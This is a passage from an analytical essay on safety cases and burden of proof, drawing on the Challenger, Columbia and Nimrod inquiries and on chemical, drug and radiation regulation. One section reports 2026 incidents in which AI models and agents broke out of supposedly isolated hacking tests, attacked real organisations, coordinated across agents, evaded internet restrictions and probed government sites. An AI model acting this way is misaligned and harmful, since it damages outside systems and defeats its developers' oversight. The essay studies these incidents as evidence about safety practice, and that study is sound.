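One group of counterexamples showed that a calculation can hide missing or contrary evidence. For example, a safety argument for a press might cover 21 hazards, each scored from 1 to 5 for how well the manufacturer has controlled it. If 20 hazards score 5 and one scores 1, the simple average is 4.8, which is nearly full marks even if the hazard that scored 1 is the risk of crushed hands.

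Another group showed that the result can depend on how engineers divide up the hazards. They might count the press closing too early and closing too fast as one hazard or two. If an assessor gives every entry 95 per cent out of habit and multiplies, merging ten hazards into five raises the result from 60 to 77 per cent, even though the press is the same.

The evidence in favour of the techniques was thin. In one experiment, 31 master's students judged steps in arguments on a five-point scale. The technique's answers differed from theirs by about one point, roughly as much as a student's own answers differed when judging the same step twice. This is encouraging, but the experimenters had used the students' judgements to set up the technique. Another team gave a presentation to 21 safety experts and asked whether its technique would make assessments more accurate. Thirteen agreed and eight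 were neutral, but none had data on whether it did.

Graydon and Holloway concluded that nobody should recommend such figures as a basis for approving a critical system without further validation. Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, have since proposed a method they describe as simple, systematic and sound. To meet Graydon and Holloway's standard, a supporter would need both sound mathematics and controlled experiments or historical studies showing that the figures are trustworthy. Barrett and colleagues found confidence hard to quantify but thought the attempt could still improve a safety case.

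### Doubts that nobody lists

Lists of defeaters can be incomplete, just as lists of hazards can, so a safety case may address every listed defeater and still be wrong.

One remedy is to have outsiders challenge the case. In *Wilkinson Review of Leveson Paper* (2011), Wilkinson, who helped to develop the British and Australian offshore regimes, agrees with Leveson about confirmation bias and says that both regimes rely on rigorous challenge by the regulator for that reason. Leveson doubts that many countries can afford this. By her count, Norway had about 100 highly trained staff to check 105 offshore installations, while the United States had about 60 inspectors for 3,500. She also describes a European regulator who accepted companies' probability calculations because the systems were too complex for his staff to understand, and who had no answer when she asked how they could tell whether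 the calculations were even reasonable.

A second team can also help to estimate roughly how many doubts are missing. Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by marking some and counting how many fish in a later catch are marked, and software engineers have used the same method for undiscovered faults. Suppose one team lists 20 doubts, and another, working separately, lists 15, of which ten are also on the first list. The second team found half of the first team's doubts, so its 15 are probably about half of all the doubts, which makes the total about 30. Together the teams have found 25, so about five are missing. The estimate will be too low if both teams tend to think of the same things, as people with the same training often do.

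Another remedy is to include the standing defeater "something was missed" in every safety case. The developer can never eliminate it. If the reviewer puts its probability at 5 per cent, confidence in the case can't rise above 95 per cent, however well the developer answers everything else. This gives the developer a reason to add protections that don't depend on a list of failures, such as a way to shut the system down. But the same sentence would appear in the safety cases of good and bad systems, and reviewers would soon learn to skip it. To be informative, it needs evidence from the search for doubts about the particular system. The team should keep looking if the last month of review produced eight new doubts, but three months without any, despite a fresh team's efforts, would make it less likely that something was missed.

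The boundaries of the argument also affect which failures people think of. Habli, Hawkins and colleagues (2025) write in *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* that most work on safety cases for the most advanced AI considers what a model can do, apart from any particular use. They propose a larger argument, drawn in goal structuring notation, that connects claims about the model to claims about the system around it and the ethics of using it. In one of their examples, an AI system that recommends treatment for sepsis might unnecessarily recommend a drug that raises blood pressure for a patient whose blood pressure is already high. An analyst who looked only for dangerous abilities in the model would have no reason to list that failure. The larger argument gives people more places to look for failures, but it also needs more premises, each of them uncertain.

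The third remedy is to keep updating the safety case while the system is in use. Operators can add each near miss as a new defeater and check whether the old answers still hold. Feakins and colleagues complain that AI safety cases tend to begin too late for this, when the developer has finished the model and wants to release it. They contrast this with aircraft, which are safe because of engineering decisions made throughout development, not merely because they didn't crash in tests. A doubt raised early can change how a developer trains its model, while one raised just before release mostly leads to more tests or a delay. Updates during use also can't help if the first sign of a missed failure is the catastrophe.

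Any of these remedies can become a formality. In *Probative Blindness*, Rae and Alexander describe safety work that raises people's confidence more than is justified by what it reveals about real problems. A long table of defeaters, all marked "eliminated", could easily have that effect. Reviewers can ask whether any doubt ever led the developer to change the system or weaken a claim. If none did, the developer may have listed only doubts that it already knew how to answer.

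Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, objects that safety cases are bad for how developers think and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. Feakins and colleagues reply that collecting evidence about risks throughout development is already part of established practice. That may be a good defence of safety cases in nuclear power, but by their own account AI safety cases do not yet match established practice.

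### Do safety cases reduce accidents?

There is no good evidence on whether safety cases reduce accidents. Leveson points out that civil aviation and SUBSAFE, the American navy's submarine safety programme, have excellent safety records without them. She also claimed that some industries with safety cases, such as offshore oil, have had much higher accident rates. Wilkinson replies that she gave no source and that data from the North Sea do not support her. He considers submarines a poor comparison for oil platforms, because one organisation runs a small number of similar submarine designs, while many companies run platforms that differ greatly. Britain's good record on workplace safety is also weak evidence for safety cases, since Leveson says it predates them by at least a century.

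Major accidents are too rare to show quickly whether safety cases reduce them. Suppose an industry has had one disaster every 20 years on average, and then adopts safety cases. Even if safety cases made no difference, the industry would have a 37 per cent chance of getting through the next 20 years without a disaster. By the rule of three, it would need about 60 years without one to show that the rate had fallen, and by then much else about the industry would have changed too. Ordinary workplace injuries are more frequent, but Wilkinson notes that their rate does not track the risk of a major disaster.

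The available studies mostly report opinions. In 2003 the consultancy Vectra reviewed the literature on the British regime and found good support for the view that safety cases improve the identification and control of hazards. Some organisations had never examined their operations so systematically before. Vectra found mixed views on whether safety cases improved safety culture, and some companies doubted that the benefits justified the cost.

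In *Safety Cases: An Impending Crisis?*, Habli, Alexander and Hawkins (2021) consider the evidence for the value of safety cases poor, although all three work on them. They say the main review of whether safety cases are effective relied on interviews and existing literature, which contained little systematic data. Few companies publish their safety cases, and none is likely to build the same system twice to compare methods. *The BIG Argument*, which Habli and Hawkins also helped write, accepts that industries adopt safety cases because the idea seems sensible, not because anyone has conclusively shown that they work.

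Habli, Alexander and Hawkins want researchers to study how safety cases might improve safety, as well as whether they do. Writing a safety case may, for example, help engineers understand the system better. If so, software that writes the argument for them could make the system less safe even while improving the document.

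## Accidents in which danger had to be proved

Accident statistics can't show whether requiring proof of safety helps, but official inquiries describe how the requirement worked or failed in particular cases. Before both space shuttle disasters, NASA's rules required proof that the shuttle was safe, but its managers ended up asking engineers to prove that it was dangerous.

### Challenger

NASA held a Flight Readiness Review before each shuttle flight, which put the burden of proof on whoever wanted to fly. Contractors certified in writing that the parts they had built were ready, and three higher levels of management then reviewed the certificates.

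Morton Thiokol built the shuttle's two solid rocket boosters. Rubber O-rings sealed the joints between each booster's segments. Since 1982 NASA had listed these seals as having no backup, so a failure could destroy the shuttle. On 27 January 1986 NASA postponed Challenger's launch because of crosswinds. It rescheduled the launch for the next morning, when forecasters expected a temperature of about 26°F (−3°C).

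Nobody knew whether the O-rings would seal quickly enough in such cold. In the coldest earlier launch, with the O-rings at 53°F (12°C), hot gas had leaked past a seal and left jet-black soot. Roger Boisjoly, a Thiokol engineer, said that sealing a joint with a cold ring was like shoving a brick into a crack instead of a sponge. But gas had also leaked in a launch at 75°F (24°C), and he couldn't quantify the danger when NASA staff asked him to.

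In a telephone conference that evening, Thiokol recommended not launching below 53°F. George Hardy, of the NASA centre that managed the boosters, said he was appalled but would not launch against the contractor's advice. His colleague Lawrence Mulloy objected that NASA had flown 24 times without a temperature limit for the joints, and that a limit might prevent it from launching until April. Thiokol's managers asked for time to confer and took about thirty minutes. Boisjoly and another engineer kept objecting to the launch. A senior manager then told Robert Lund, the vice-president of engineering, to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat, and Thiokol changed its recommendation. Challenger broke up 73 seconds after lift-off the next day, and all seven people on board died.

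Lund later told the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident that his company had always had to show that it was ready to fly, and that he realised only days afterwards that the roles had switched. "We couldn't prove absolutely that that motor wouldn't work," he said. Richard Feynman, a physicist on the Commission, pointed out that such a proof was impossible. Five of the six joints of this kind held, so any claim to have proved that all the seals would fail would have been wrong.

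Suppose that each joint had a one in six chance of failing in the cold, independently of the others. The chance that at least one of them would fail is

1 − (5/6)⁶ ≈ 67 per cent.

An engineer could therefore have expected any given seal to hold while still expecting the shuttle to be lost. Asking for proof of failure sets the threshold derived earlier, W/(W + H), at 100 per cent, which makes sense only if a delay is incomparably worse than a disaster.

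Part of the disagreement was about the size of W, the loss from holding back. Thiokol's first suggestion that day was to wait until noon or the afternoon, a delay of a few hours. Mulloy was thinking of a limit that would apply to every later launch. A permanent limit does need more evidence than a short delay, but that was no reason to refuse the short delay.

The Presidential Commission concluded that Thiokol's management had reversed its position at NASA's urging, against the views of its engineers, to accommodate a major customer. It also found that the officials who made the final decision had never heard of the engineers' objection. The launch director testified that if he had known about it, he would not have launched below 53°F.

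### Did anyone break the rules?

The sociologist Diane Vaughan had studied corporate misconduct, and Aerossurance's *NASA Challenger Launch Decision* recounts that early press coverage of the Challenger accident led her to expect misconduct at NASA too. In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), she argued instead that people had largely followed the rules. Over several years they had used the proper procedures to accept more and more damage to the O-rings, until damage that had once been a warning seemed normal. She called this the "normalization of deviance".

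Much of the testimony fits her account. In July 1985, after an unusually bad case of erosion, NASA imposed a formal restriction on further launches, and Mulloy formally waived it for six flights in a row. The booster project did not classify O-ring erosion as an anomaly, so nobody had to log and explain it before the next flight. The night before the launch, one of Thiokol's reasons for going ahead was that a ring could survive three times the worst erosion yet seen, but a margin defined this way allows more damage each time a worse case occurs.

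Hardy testified that the telephone conference was much like the discussions before many earlier flights, whereas Lund remembered a reversal of the burden of proof. Both may be right. NASA's managers were used to demanding data from a contractor who claimed that its booster was ready. When the contractor claimed that the booster was not ready, the same demand meant that it had to prove danger instead of safety. Requiring everyone to prove their claims favors whatever is already scheduled, because it goes ahead if nobody can prove anything.

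The two readings suggest different remedies. If managers kept a known danger from their superiors, NASA needed better ways for engineers to reach senior officials. On Vaughan's reading this might not have been enough, because those officials had seen the same run of successful flights and might have accepted the damage too. They said they would have stopped the launch, but they said so after the accident. Her account supports setting limits that stay fixed however many flights return safely.

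The loss of Columbia supports Vaughan's account. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board compared it with the loss of Challenger and used her phrase "normalization of deviance" in the title of a section on how NASA had come to accept the danger behind each accident.

### Columbia

NASA's original design requirements prohibited the shuttle's external fuel tank from shedding debris that could endanger the crew, but the tank still shed foam insulation. According to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003), foam loss was visible on 65 of the 79 missions with usable photographs. After the Challenger accident, the shuttle programme's manager cited foam as an example of how well NASA handled risk.

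Under another rule, once NASA had classified a problem as an "in-flight anomaly", someone had to solve it or prove it harmless before the next launch. In October 2002 a large piece of foam broke off near one of the struts that joined the tank to the shuttle. NASA's photo analysts recommended classifying the loss as an anomaly, as NASA had done with every other such loss it knew of. Managers instead asked for a study of the cause, and the study's deadline slipped until after Columbia's next flight.

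Columbia took off on 16 January 2003, and 82 seconds later foam from the same place hit its left wing. Engineers had no clear view of the damage, so they estimated it with a computer program called Crater, although the piece of foam was about 400 times as large as the standard one in the program's database. Crater predicted damage deeper than the thickness of the heat-resistant tiles. The engineers discounted this prediction because the program normally overestimated damage.

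Engineers wanted the Department of Defense to photograph Columbia's wing in orbit, and staff made three requests. Managers asked whether there was a "mandatory need" for the pictures, a phrase that most of the engineers could not define when the Columbia Accident Investigation Board later asked them. To establish the need, the engineers had to show that the wing was probably damaged, which they could not do without the pictures. The Board found that managers had required engineers to prove that the shuttle was unsafe, when the usual requirement was to prove that it was safe. No one took the pictures. On 1 February, hot gas entered the wing during re-entry, and Columbia broke up 16 minutes before it was due to land, killing all seven astronauts.

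The engineers concluded that their analysis showed no threat to the flight, but they stressed how uncertain the analysis was, and most of them still wanted the pictures. At the decisive meeting, the managers heard the conclusion with only a brief mention of the uncertainty, and no one asked about the engineers' assumptions.

The managers also drew confidence from earlier flights. They knew of four on which foam had come off in this place, and all four had landed safely. This is weak evidence, because even if each such foam loss had a 53 per cent chance of destroying the shuttle, all four flights would still land safely about 5 per cent of the time. Smaller debris had damaged the shuttle on every flight, and more than 100 flights had returned, but those flights were little guide to what a piece the size of a large cooler would do.

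A NASA expert on the tiles thought that nothing could be done about severe damage. If so, pictures would have been useless. After the accident, NASA examined this belief at the Board's request. By working around the clock, its staff could have had another shuttle, Atlantis, ready by 10 February without skipping any necessary tests. Columbia's crew could have survived until 15 February, when they would have run out of the canisters that removed carbon dioxide from the air. The Board considered a rescue challenging but feasible if managers had known of the damage before the seventh day of the flight. Because the managers presumed that nothing could be done about a damaged wing, they lacked the best reason to check their presumption that the wing was sound.

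### Nimrod

The Ministry of Defence required a safety case for the Nimrod, the patrol aircraft that burned over Afghanistan in 2006. This correctly put the formal burden of proof on those claiming the aircraft was safe, and nobody had asked an engineer to prove it was dangerous. BAE Systems and a ministry team wrote the safety case, with QinetiQ as independent adviser.

According to *The Nimrod Review* (Haddon-Cave, 2009), the Nimrod's safety case took almost four years and cost more than £400,000, but those involved widely assumed that the aircraft was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years. The review called writing the safety case an "archaeological" exercise, as Human Factors 101's *A failure of leadership, culture and priorities* explains. The writers collected old design documents to show that the aircraft was safe, and did not look for gaps in its safety. The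 confirmation bias discussed earlier would have made gaps hard to see even if they had looked.

The writers should have treated it as uncertain whether leaking fuel could reach pipes hot enough to ignite it. Thirty years without such a fire did not settle the question because, by the rule of three, that record is compatible with one fire somewhere in the fleet every ten years. Engineers had also modified the fleet during those years, notably to allow refuelling in the air. XV230, the aircraft that was lost, caught fire after refuelling this way. The crew could not reach the fire, and that part of the fuselage had no automatic system to put it out.

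Haddon-Cave concluded that a competent safety case would have identified the danger and prevented the loss. He later told the oil industry's Piper 25 conference that the government had accepted almost all of his 84 recommendations, many of which concerned who was responsible for what. In this case, the standard of proof dropped so low that a collection of old paperwork could meet it, but the burden of proof did not move from one side to the other as it had at NASA.

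### Test environments that were not isolated

In 2026 two AI companies discovered that they had wrongly presumed their hacking tests were isolated. To find out how well a model can hack, developers let it attack practice targets in an environment that is supposed to have no connection to anyone else's computers. Because of this isolation, they don't first have to show that the model is harmless. A successful attack does no harm if the model can't reach any real system, so H is close to zero, but if the isolation fails, the test itself may cause harm.

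On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three real organisations during cybersecurity tests dating back to April. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) attributes this to misconfigured tests. Anthropic reported at the end of August, in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), that it had halted external cybersecurity tests and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

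OpenAI's case involved AI agents, models that use software tools to carry out long tasks by themselves. On 16 July, Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers, disclosed an attack that had taken place between 11 and 13 July. OpenAI found on 20 July that its own agents had probably been responsible, according to the *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026). METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, investigated independently and reported in August that about 1,200 agents had taken part in the test. These agents were supposed to be isolated from each other too, but they had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 had joined the attack.

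OpenAI paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks and, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026), kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. Isolation failed again on 20 September, when, the Press Trust of India reported, an agent in training got past restrictions on its internet access and queried an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that training run and then paused all other training, testing and tool use for its most capable models. The Associated Press linked the pause to earlier incidents in which agents had probed American government websites. OpenAI said it would resume training only when it was confident it had additional safeguards. This amounts to a presumption of vulnerability in which OpenAI must both supply the proof of safety and judge whether it is good enough.

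Boisjoly had a doubt to raise, but a presumption engineers build into a test environment can fail without anyone having doubted it, because people who believe the environment is closed have little reason to watch for something leaving it. A developer could instead treat every test environment as connected to the outside until a skilled person has tried to get out and failed. That would catch a careless configuration. The person's failure is weaker evidence about a model that may search for gaps more patiently, for the same reason that a low accident rate is weak evidence of safety from attack.

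### The decisions nobody investigated

After the Columbia accident, a commentary published by Today called it a delusion to assume that a critical system is safe merely because nothing indicates otherwise. It blamed the same delusion for the loss of Challenger, the disappearance of four Mars probes in 1999 and the Hubble telescope's faulty mirror. These examples are all failures, and governments do not set up commissions to study the cases in which people made the same assumption and were right. We would need to know how common those cases are to judge the assumption.

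| | The system had a serious flaw | It had no serious flaw |
|---|---|---|
| Managers went ahead | Sometimes a disaster, then an inquiry | An ordinary success, which nobody investigates |
| Managers held back | A disaster avoided, often without anyone knowing | A needless delay, soon forgotten |

The inquiries into the two shuttle disasters found that NASA managers' demand for proof of danger contributed to both, but that finding doesn't establish how dangerous the demand was. If managers had made it before every flight, it would also have preceded more than 100 safe landings. It would look far more dangerous if they had made it only before the two disasters. The inquiries would have found the same thing in either case.

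The Columbia Accident Investigation Board concluded that uneven camera coverage probably explained why five of the seven known flights on which foam had come off near the strut were Columbia's. The cluster had at first looked like a pattern that NASA should have noticed. For years, only Columbia and Challenger had carried a camera that photographed the tank after it separated, and NASA had usable pictures from 26 of Columbia's 28 flights but only 14 of Discovery's 30. If the seven foam losses had fallen at random among all 113 flights, Columbia would have had five or more of them about 1 per cent of the time. Among the photographed flights alone, the figure is about 5 per cent, so the cameras account for much of the coincidence, though perhaps not all of it.

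Accident inquiries occasionally uncover a decision that did no harm. On the morning of Challenger's launch there was thick ice on the launch pad, and Rockwell, which had built the orbiter, could not predict where the engines would throw it. One of its vice-presidents had told NASA that he could not prove the launch was safe, although NASA normally required such proof. In the Presidential Commission's view, NASA seemed to want Rockwell to show that a launch would be dangerous, when someone should have had to show that it would be safe. This criticism concerned the ice, not the O-rings, and the Commission found that the ice had played no part in the accident. NASA's managers therefore seem to have reversed the burden of proof twice within a day, though only the O-ring decision had fatal results. Few people would have heard of either decision if the accident had not led to an inquiry.

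Some near misses are also absent from the evidence, which makes a presumption of safety look better than it was. Foam had come off near the strut six times before, but NASA had noticed only four of these losses. It found the other two when the Board made it review its old film. Similarly, OpenAI traced the attack on Hugging Face to its own agents only after Hugging Face had disclosed it, so other test environments may have leaked without any victim noticing.

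An organisation could collect better evidence by recording its decisions before it knows how they turn out. Whenever managers overrule a technical objection for lack of proof, someone would write down the objection, the evidence and each side's estimate of the probability of serious harm. After a few hundred entries, the organisation could compare the outcomes with those of decisions that nobody had objected to. Even then it would learn mostly about minor failures, because disasters are rare.

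Missing successes matter less when holding back does little harm. Counting Columbia's last flight, NASA had lost two shuttles in 113 flights, about 1.8 per cent, so presuming that each flight would be safe was right more than 98 per cent of the time. But if losing a shuttle and its crew is 500 times as bad as a postponement, postponing is better whenever it would remove a danger with more than about a 0.2 per cent chance of destroying the shuttle. Waiting for a warmer day would probably have removed the danger to Challenger. A delay would not have repaired Columbia's wing, but a photograph of it might have shown that the crew needed rescuing.

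## Default rules for chemicals, drugs and radiation

Regulators of chemicals, medicines and radiation have judged thousands of products, presuming some safe and others unsafe. Most of these products never caused a disaster, so the regulators' records include many of the uneventful decisions that accident inquiries miss. But when a rule lets a substance go untested, any harm from that substance is usually not counted.

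### Chemicals already on the market

The American Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976 let companies keep selling chemicals already in use unless the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) showed that one posed an "unreasonable risk". About 62,000 chemicals were on the market when EPA began its reviews in 1979. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported in 2006 that EPA had required tests on fewer than 200 of them. In 2009 GAO reported that EPA had restricted only five existing chemicals since 1976.

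These figures don't show how many of the other chemicals were dangerous, and the agency had little way to find out. GAO's *Chemical Regulation* (2013) explains that the agency had to demonstrate certain risks before it could demand data from a company. Columbia's engineers had faced the same problem when they asked for photographs. The agency had more success when it asked companies to provide data voluntarily. They agreed to do so for about 2,800 chemicals made or imported in large quantities, but declined to do so for more than 200 others.

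New chemicals went through a review before sale, but GAO found in 2005 that companies did not have to test them first, so the reviews gave limited assurance.

Asbestos became the test of what "unreasonable risk" meant. The EPA spent ten years preparing a ban on most uses, which it issued in 1989. It estimated that the ban would save 202 lives, or 148 if future benefits were discounted, at a cost of $450–800 million, or about $2–5 million per life. The Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, overturned most of the ban in *Corrosion Proof Fittings v. EPA* (1991). The law required the least burdensome measure that would be adequate, and the court held that the agency had not properly considered milder ones. The court also found that the agency had neglected the dangers of substitutes, such as car brakes that might not stop as well.

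The court's ruling was reasonable for some products. By its figures, banning asbestos pipe would have cost $43–76 million per life saved, which was not apparent from the average for the whole ban. Nakayama (1992) defended the ruling as a check on wasteful regulation, since giving up a useful substance also has disadvantages. But the court also let the agency ban products that American companies had stopped making. It therefore gave the benefit of the doubt only to products with current sales, though the asbestos was equally dangerous in both groups.

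According to Rothschild (2024), the agency never again tried to ban a chemical under the old law. After the asbestos ruling, officials expected any ban to take years of work and then fail in court.

Congress amended the law in 2016, partly because of long-standing concerns that the agency lacked the power to obtain information and regulate (Yen and Bowers, *Title I of the Toxic Substances Control Act (TSCA)*, 2021). The amendment dropped the "least burdensome" requirement, let the agency order tests without first showing a risk, and stopped companies from selling a new chemical until the agency had made a decision on it. In 2024 the agency banned chrysotile, the only kind of asbestos that companies still imported. It has also missed many deadlines for reviewing chemicals, partly because it planned its workforce poorly, according to GAO's *EPA Chemical Reviews* (2023). When products have to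 wait for a decision, a shortage of reviewers lengthens the delay that the presumption causes.

### Data before sale in Europe

The European Union's REACH regulation took effect in 2007 under the slogan "no data, no market". A company that makes or imports at least one tonne of a substance a year must register it and supply data on its hazards, with more data for larger quantities. Companies could keep selling existing substances before registering them, but had to register the last of them by 2018. By then they had registered about 21,500 substances.

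| | United States, 1976 law | European Union, REACH |
|---|---|---|
| Who had to act first to get data | The agency, by showing a risk | The company, by registering |
| Existing substances with data or tests required | Fewer than 200 by 2006 | About 21,500 registered by 2018 |
| Who had to justify a restriction | The agency | Usually the authorities |
| Substances controlled | Five by 2009 | 59 entries by 2022 on a list of those that need permission, plus separate restrictions |

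A company can sometimes register a substance without new tests, by using old studies or inferring the substance's properties from those of a similar one. German officials who checked registrations for the highest-volume substances reported in 2018 that about a third failed to meet the data requirements.

REACH moved the burden of production to industry but left most of the burden of persuasion with governments. A company must provide data to sell a solvent, but officials who want to restrict it must still show an unacceptable risk. The exception is the list of 59, which covers substances such as carcinogens. To keep using one, a company must show that it controls the risk adequately, or that the benefits outweigh the risk and no suitable alternative exists.

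GAO contrasted the failed American ban on asbestos with Europe's success in largely banning it. That contrast is weak evidence about REACH, because the European Union adopted its ban in 1999, eight years before REACH took effect. European officials had enough evidence against asbestos to act under an earlier law that required them to find the evidence themselves. REACH's demand for data matters most for poorly understood substances, and prevented illnesses are hardest to count for those.

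### Medicines

In 1937 an American company dissolved an antibacterial drug in diethylene glycol, a poison, and sold it as Elixir Sulfanilamide without testing it for toxicity. It killed more than 100 people. No law required a safety test, and officials could seize the medicine only because the word "elixir" falsely implied that it contained alcohol.

Under a 1938 US law, a manufacturer had to submit evidence of safety to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before selling a new drug. The manufacturer could then sell the drug unless the FDA objected within 60 days, a period the agency could extend. Amendments in 1962 reversed that default by requiring the FDA's approval before sale. They also required the manufacturer to show, with well-controlled studies, that the drug worked.

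Congress passed the 1962 amendments after thalidomide, a sedative sold in Europe and elsewhere, had caused severe malformations in about 10,000 babies. The United States had few cases because Frances Kelsey, an FDA reviewer, repeatedly found the American application incomplete, which restarted the review period each time. Her first specific concern was nerve damage in adults. While the company tried to satisfy her, doctors abroad discovered that the drug caused birth defects. Requiring proof of safety thus protected Americans from a harm that nobody had anticipated when the review began. But Kelsey was working under the 1938 law, so this protection was not a benefit of the 1962 amendments.

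In a 1973 paper, the economist Sam Peltzman tried to measure the effects of the 1962 amendments. Companies had introduced about 40 new drugs a year in the decade before the amendments and about 16 a year afterwards. Peltzman used pre-1962 data to predict how many drugs would have appeared without the law. His prediction was close to the old rate, and he attributed the whole shortfall to the law. He also examined sales and prices for signs that the new drugs were better than the old ones, but found little evidence of this. He concluded that patients had lost far more from missing medicines than they had saved by avoiding useless ones.

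Peltzman's prediction assumed that nothing else had changed. But research may have been getting harder, and thalidomide would have made companies and doctors more careful under any law. To account for this, Henry Grabowski, John Vernon and Lacy Glenn Thomas compared the United States in 1978 with Britain, which had not adopted the American requirement. During the 1960s the number of new drugs per dollar of research fell about sixfold in America and about threefold in Britain. If Britain shows what would have happened anyway, the American rules roughly halved the American figure. That is a large effect, but much smaller than Peltzman's method implies.

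Peltzman's estimate of the benefits also depends on doctors quickly noticing which drugs fail. The FDA had to go back and review the effectiveness of the drugs it had let onto the market between 1938 and 1962. By 1984 it had found 1,051 of 3,443 products ineffective. Doctors had prescribed some of them for decades, so sales were a poor guide to whether a drug worked.

Regulators can speed up reviews without changing who has to prove what. Since 1992 drug companies have paid fees that let the FDA hire more reviewers. Tomas Philipson and colleagues estimated in 2008 that the earlier access to drugs that this allowed had saved 140,000–310,000 years of life, and that drugs later withdrawn for safety reasons had caused the loss of at most 56,000. In the earlier notation, the fees reduced W, the harm from withholding a sound product. But Daniel Carpenter and colleagues found in the same year that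 drugs approved just before the FDA's deadlines were more likely to run into safety problems later.

A regulator can also vary the standard of proof with the disease. Trials usually limit the chance of approving an ineffective drug to 2.5 per cent. In 2019, Leah Isakov, Andrew Lo and Vahid Montazerhodjat calculated that a regulator should accept a chance of more than 20 per cent for pancreatic cancer drugs. Pancreatic cancer kills most patients quickly, and a patient who is likely to die within a year loses more by waiting than by taking a drug that turns out not to work.

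### Filling gaps inside a risk estimate

Even a regulator who has data must make assumptions to interpret it. Suppose rats that eat a large amount of a food dye develop tumours. To estimate the risk to people who eat a little of it, a scientist has to make assumptions about how rats compare with people and how large doses compare with small ones, since the data may not settle either question.

A 1983 US National Research Council report on how federal agencies estimate risk listed about 50 points at which an assessor might have to choose between scientifically plausible assumptions. It used the term "default option" for the assumption that an agency adopts as policy, "the best choice in the absence of data to the contrary". The report recommended that agencies write these choices down in advance, so that an official could not choose a convenient assumption for each chemical.

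A common default is to divide the highest dose that did animals no harm by 10, in case people are more sensitive than animals, and by another 10, because some people are more sensitive than others. If that dose is 5 milligrams per kilogram of body weight a day in rats, the acceptable human dose is 0.05. An agency may divide by up to 10 again if an important study is missing, such as one on reproduction. This gives companies a reason to do the study, since a company that finds no problem may be able to sell up to ten times as much.

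Critics object that cautious defaults multiply. Suppose a risk estimate is the product of three independent quantities, and the assessor sets each at a value with only a 5 per cent chance of being too low. If the logarithms of the quantities follow bell curves of equal width, the product lies

3 × 1.645/√3 ≈ 2.85

standard deviations above the middle of its range. It has about a 0.2 per cent chance of being too low, so the whole estimate is far more cautious than any of its parts.

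In 1994 the National Research Council advised the Environmental Protection Agency to keep its default assumptions, explain the reasons for each, and state what evidence would justify departing from it. The Council's committee could not agree on how much evidence to require. Adam Finkel argued for keeping a plausible, cautious assumption until the case against it was strong. Roger McClellan and Warner North wanted assessors to make fuller use of the best available science, even where scientists were still unsure.

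The agency had already shown what evidence could overturn a specific default. Male rats that consume limonene, a substance in orange peel, develop kidney tumours. The tumours result from the build-up of a protein that male rats produce in large amounts and people do not. In 1991 the agency decided to disregard such tumours if studies showed that the chemical increased protein droplets in the kidney, that the droplets contained this protein, and that the expected later stages of damage followed. A company could not have met this standard with only a general argument that rats differ from people.

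A third report, in 2009, proposed replacing a default only when the alternative is "clearly superior". It also drew attention to what it called missing defaults. When an agency has no data on a chemical's toxicity, it often leaves the chemical out of the calculation, which in effect assumes its risk is zero. An assessor may apply a safety factor of 100 to a well-studied chemical and then ignore an untested one. A safety case that counts only the risk from listed failures makes the same mistake.

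### Radiation without a safe dose

The best-known default in risk assessment concerns small doses of radiation. Large doses cause cancer, and according to the linear no-threshold model the extra risk is proportional to the dose all the way down to zero. A brief on the National Academies' *Beir VII*, a review of low-dose radiation, estimates that a dose of 100 millisieverts (mSv) gives about one person in 100 a cancer at some point in life. A chest X-ray delivers about 0.1 mSv and a whole-body CT scan about 10. For a dose of D mSv, the extra risk is

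0.01 × D/100.

If 10,000 workers each receive 10 mSv, the model therefore predicts ten extra cancers. But about 42 people in 100 develop cancer from other causes, so around 4,200 of the workers would have done so anyway, and chance alone could easily shift that number by 50 in either direction. Ten more would be invisible. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the effect with a conventional statistical test, researchers would have to follow large groups with and without the dose:

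| Dose | Extra cancers predicted per 10,000 people | People needed in each group |
|---|---|---|
| 100 mSv | 100 | 30,000 |
| 10 mSv | 10 | 3 million |
| 1 mSv | 1 | 300 million |

Each tenfold cut in the dose makes the necessary study 100 times as large, and even that assumes the groups don't differ in smoking or anything else that affects the result. Below a few mSv, a regulator has to rely on a default assumption.

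The main evidence for a straight line comes from survivors of the atomic bombs dropped on Japan, whose rate of solid cancers rises in proportion to dose. More than 60 per cent of the exposed survivors received less than 100 mSv. The biological argument is that radiation can break DNA in complicated ways that cells sometimes repair wrongly, and nobody has shown that repair becomes perfect below some dose. The National Academies' committee considered whether small doses might be more harmful than the model predicts, harmless or beneficial, and judged that the evidence as a whole favoured a small risk. A 2023 study of about 310,000 nuclear workers in France, Britain and the United States also found that deaths from solid cancers rose with dose.

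Opponents reply that the body repairs damage better when it arrives slowly. Devanney, in *Annual radiation limits are biological nonsense and murderously inefficient*, points to people who received large doses over many years, such as residents of a naturally radioactive part of India, without a clear increase in cancer. He also cites later analyses of the bomb survivors in which risk rises more steeply at higher doses. In men, a purely quadratic curve fitted the data about as well as one with a linear part. If risk grows with the square of the dose and is still one in 100 at 100 mSv, it is one in 10,000 at 10 mSv, and the 10,000 workers would have one extra cancer instead of ten.

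However, an upward curve does not imply a threshold, and failing to find a linear part in the data for men does not show that there isn't one. Devanney campaigns against the model, and the studies he prefers face the same statistical difficulty as other studies. His evidence gives some reason to think the straight line overstates the risk of small doses received slowly, but much less reason to treat that risk as zero.

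### The order to reconsider

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which regulates civilian nuclear power, adopted the linear model in 1991 as a matter of policy. It acknowledged that nobody had firmly established whether very low doses cause cancer, but used the model because there was no convincing evidence for a threshold. In 2021 it rejected petitions to abandon the model, some of which claimed that small doses are good for people.

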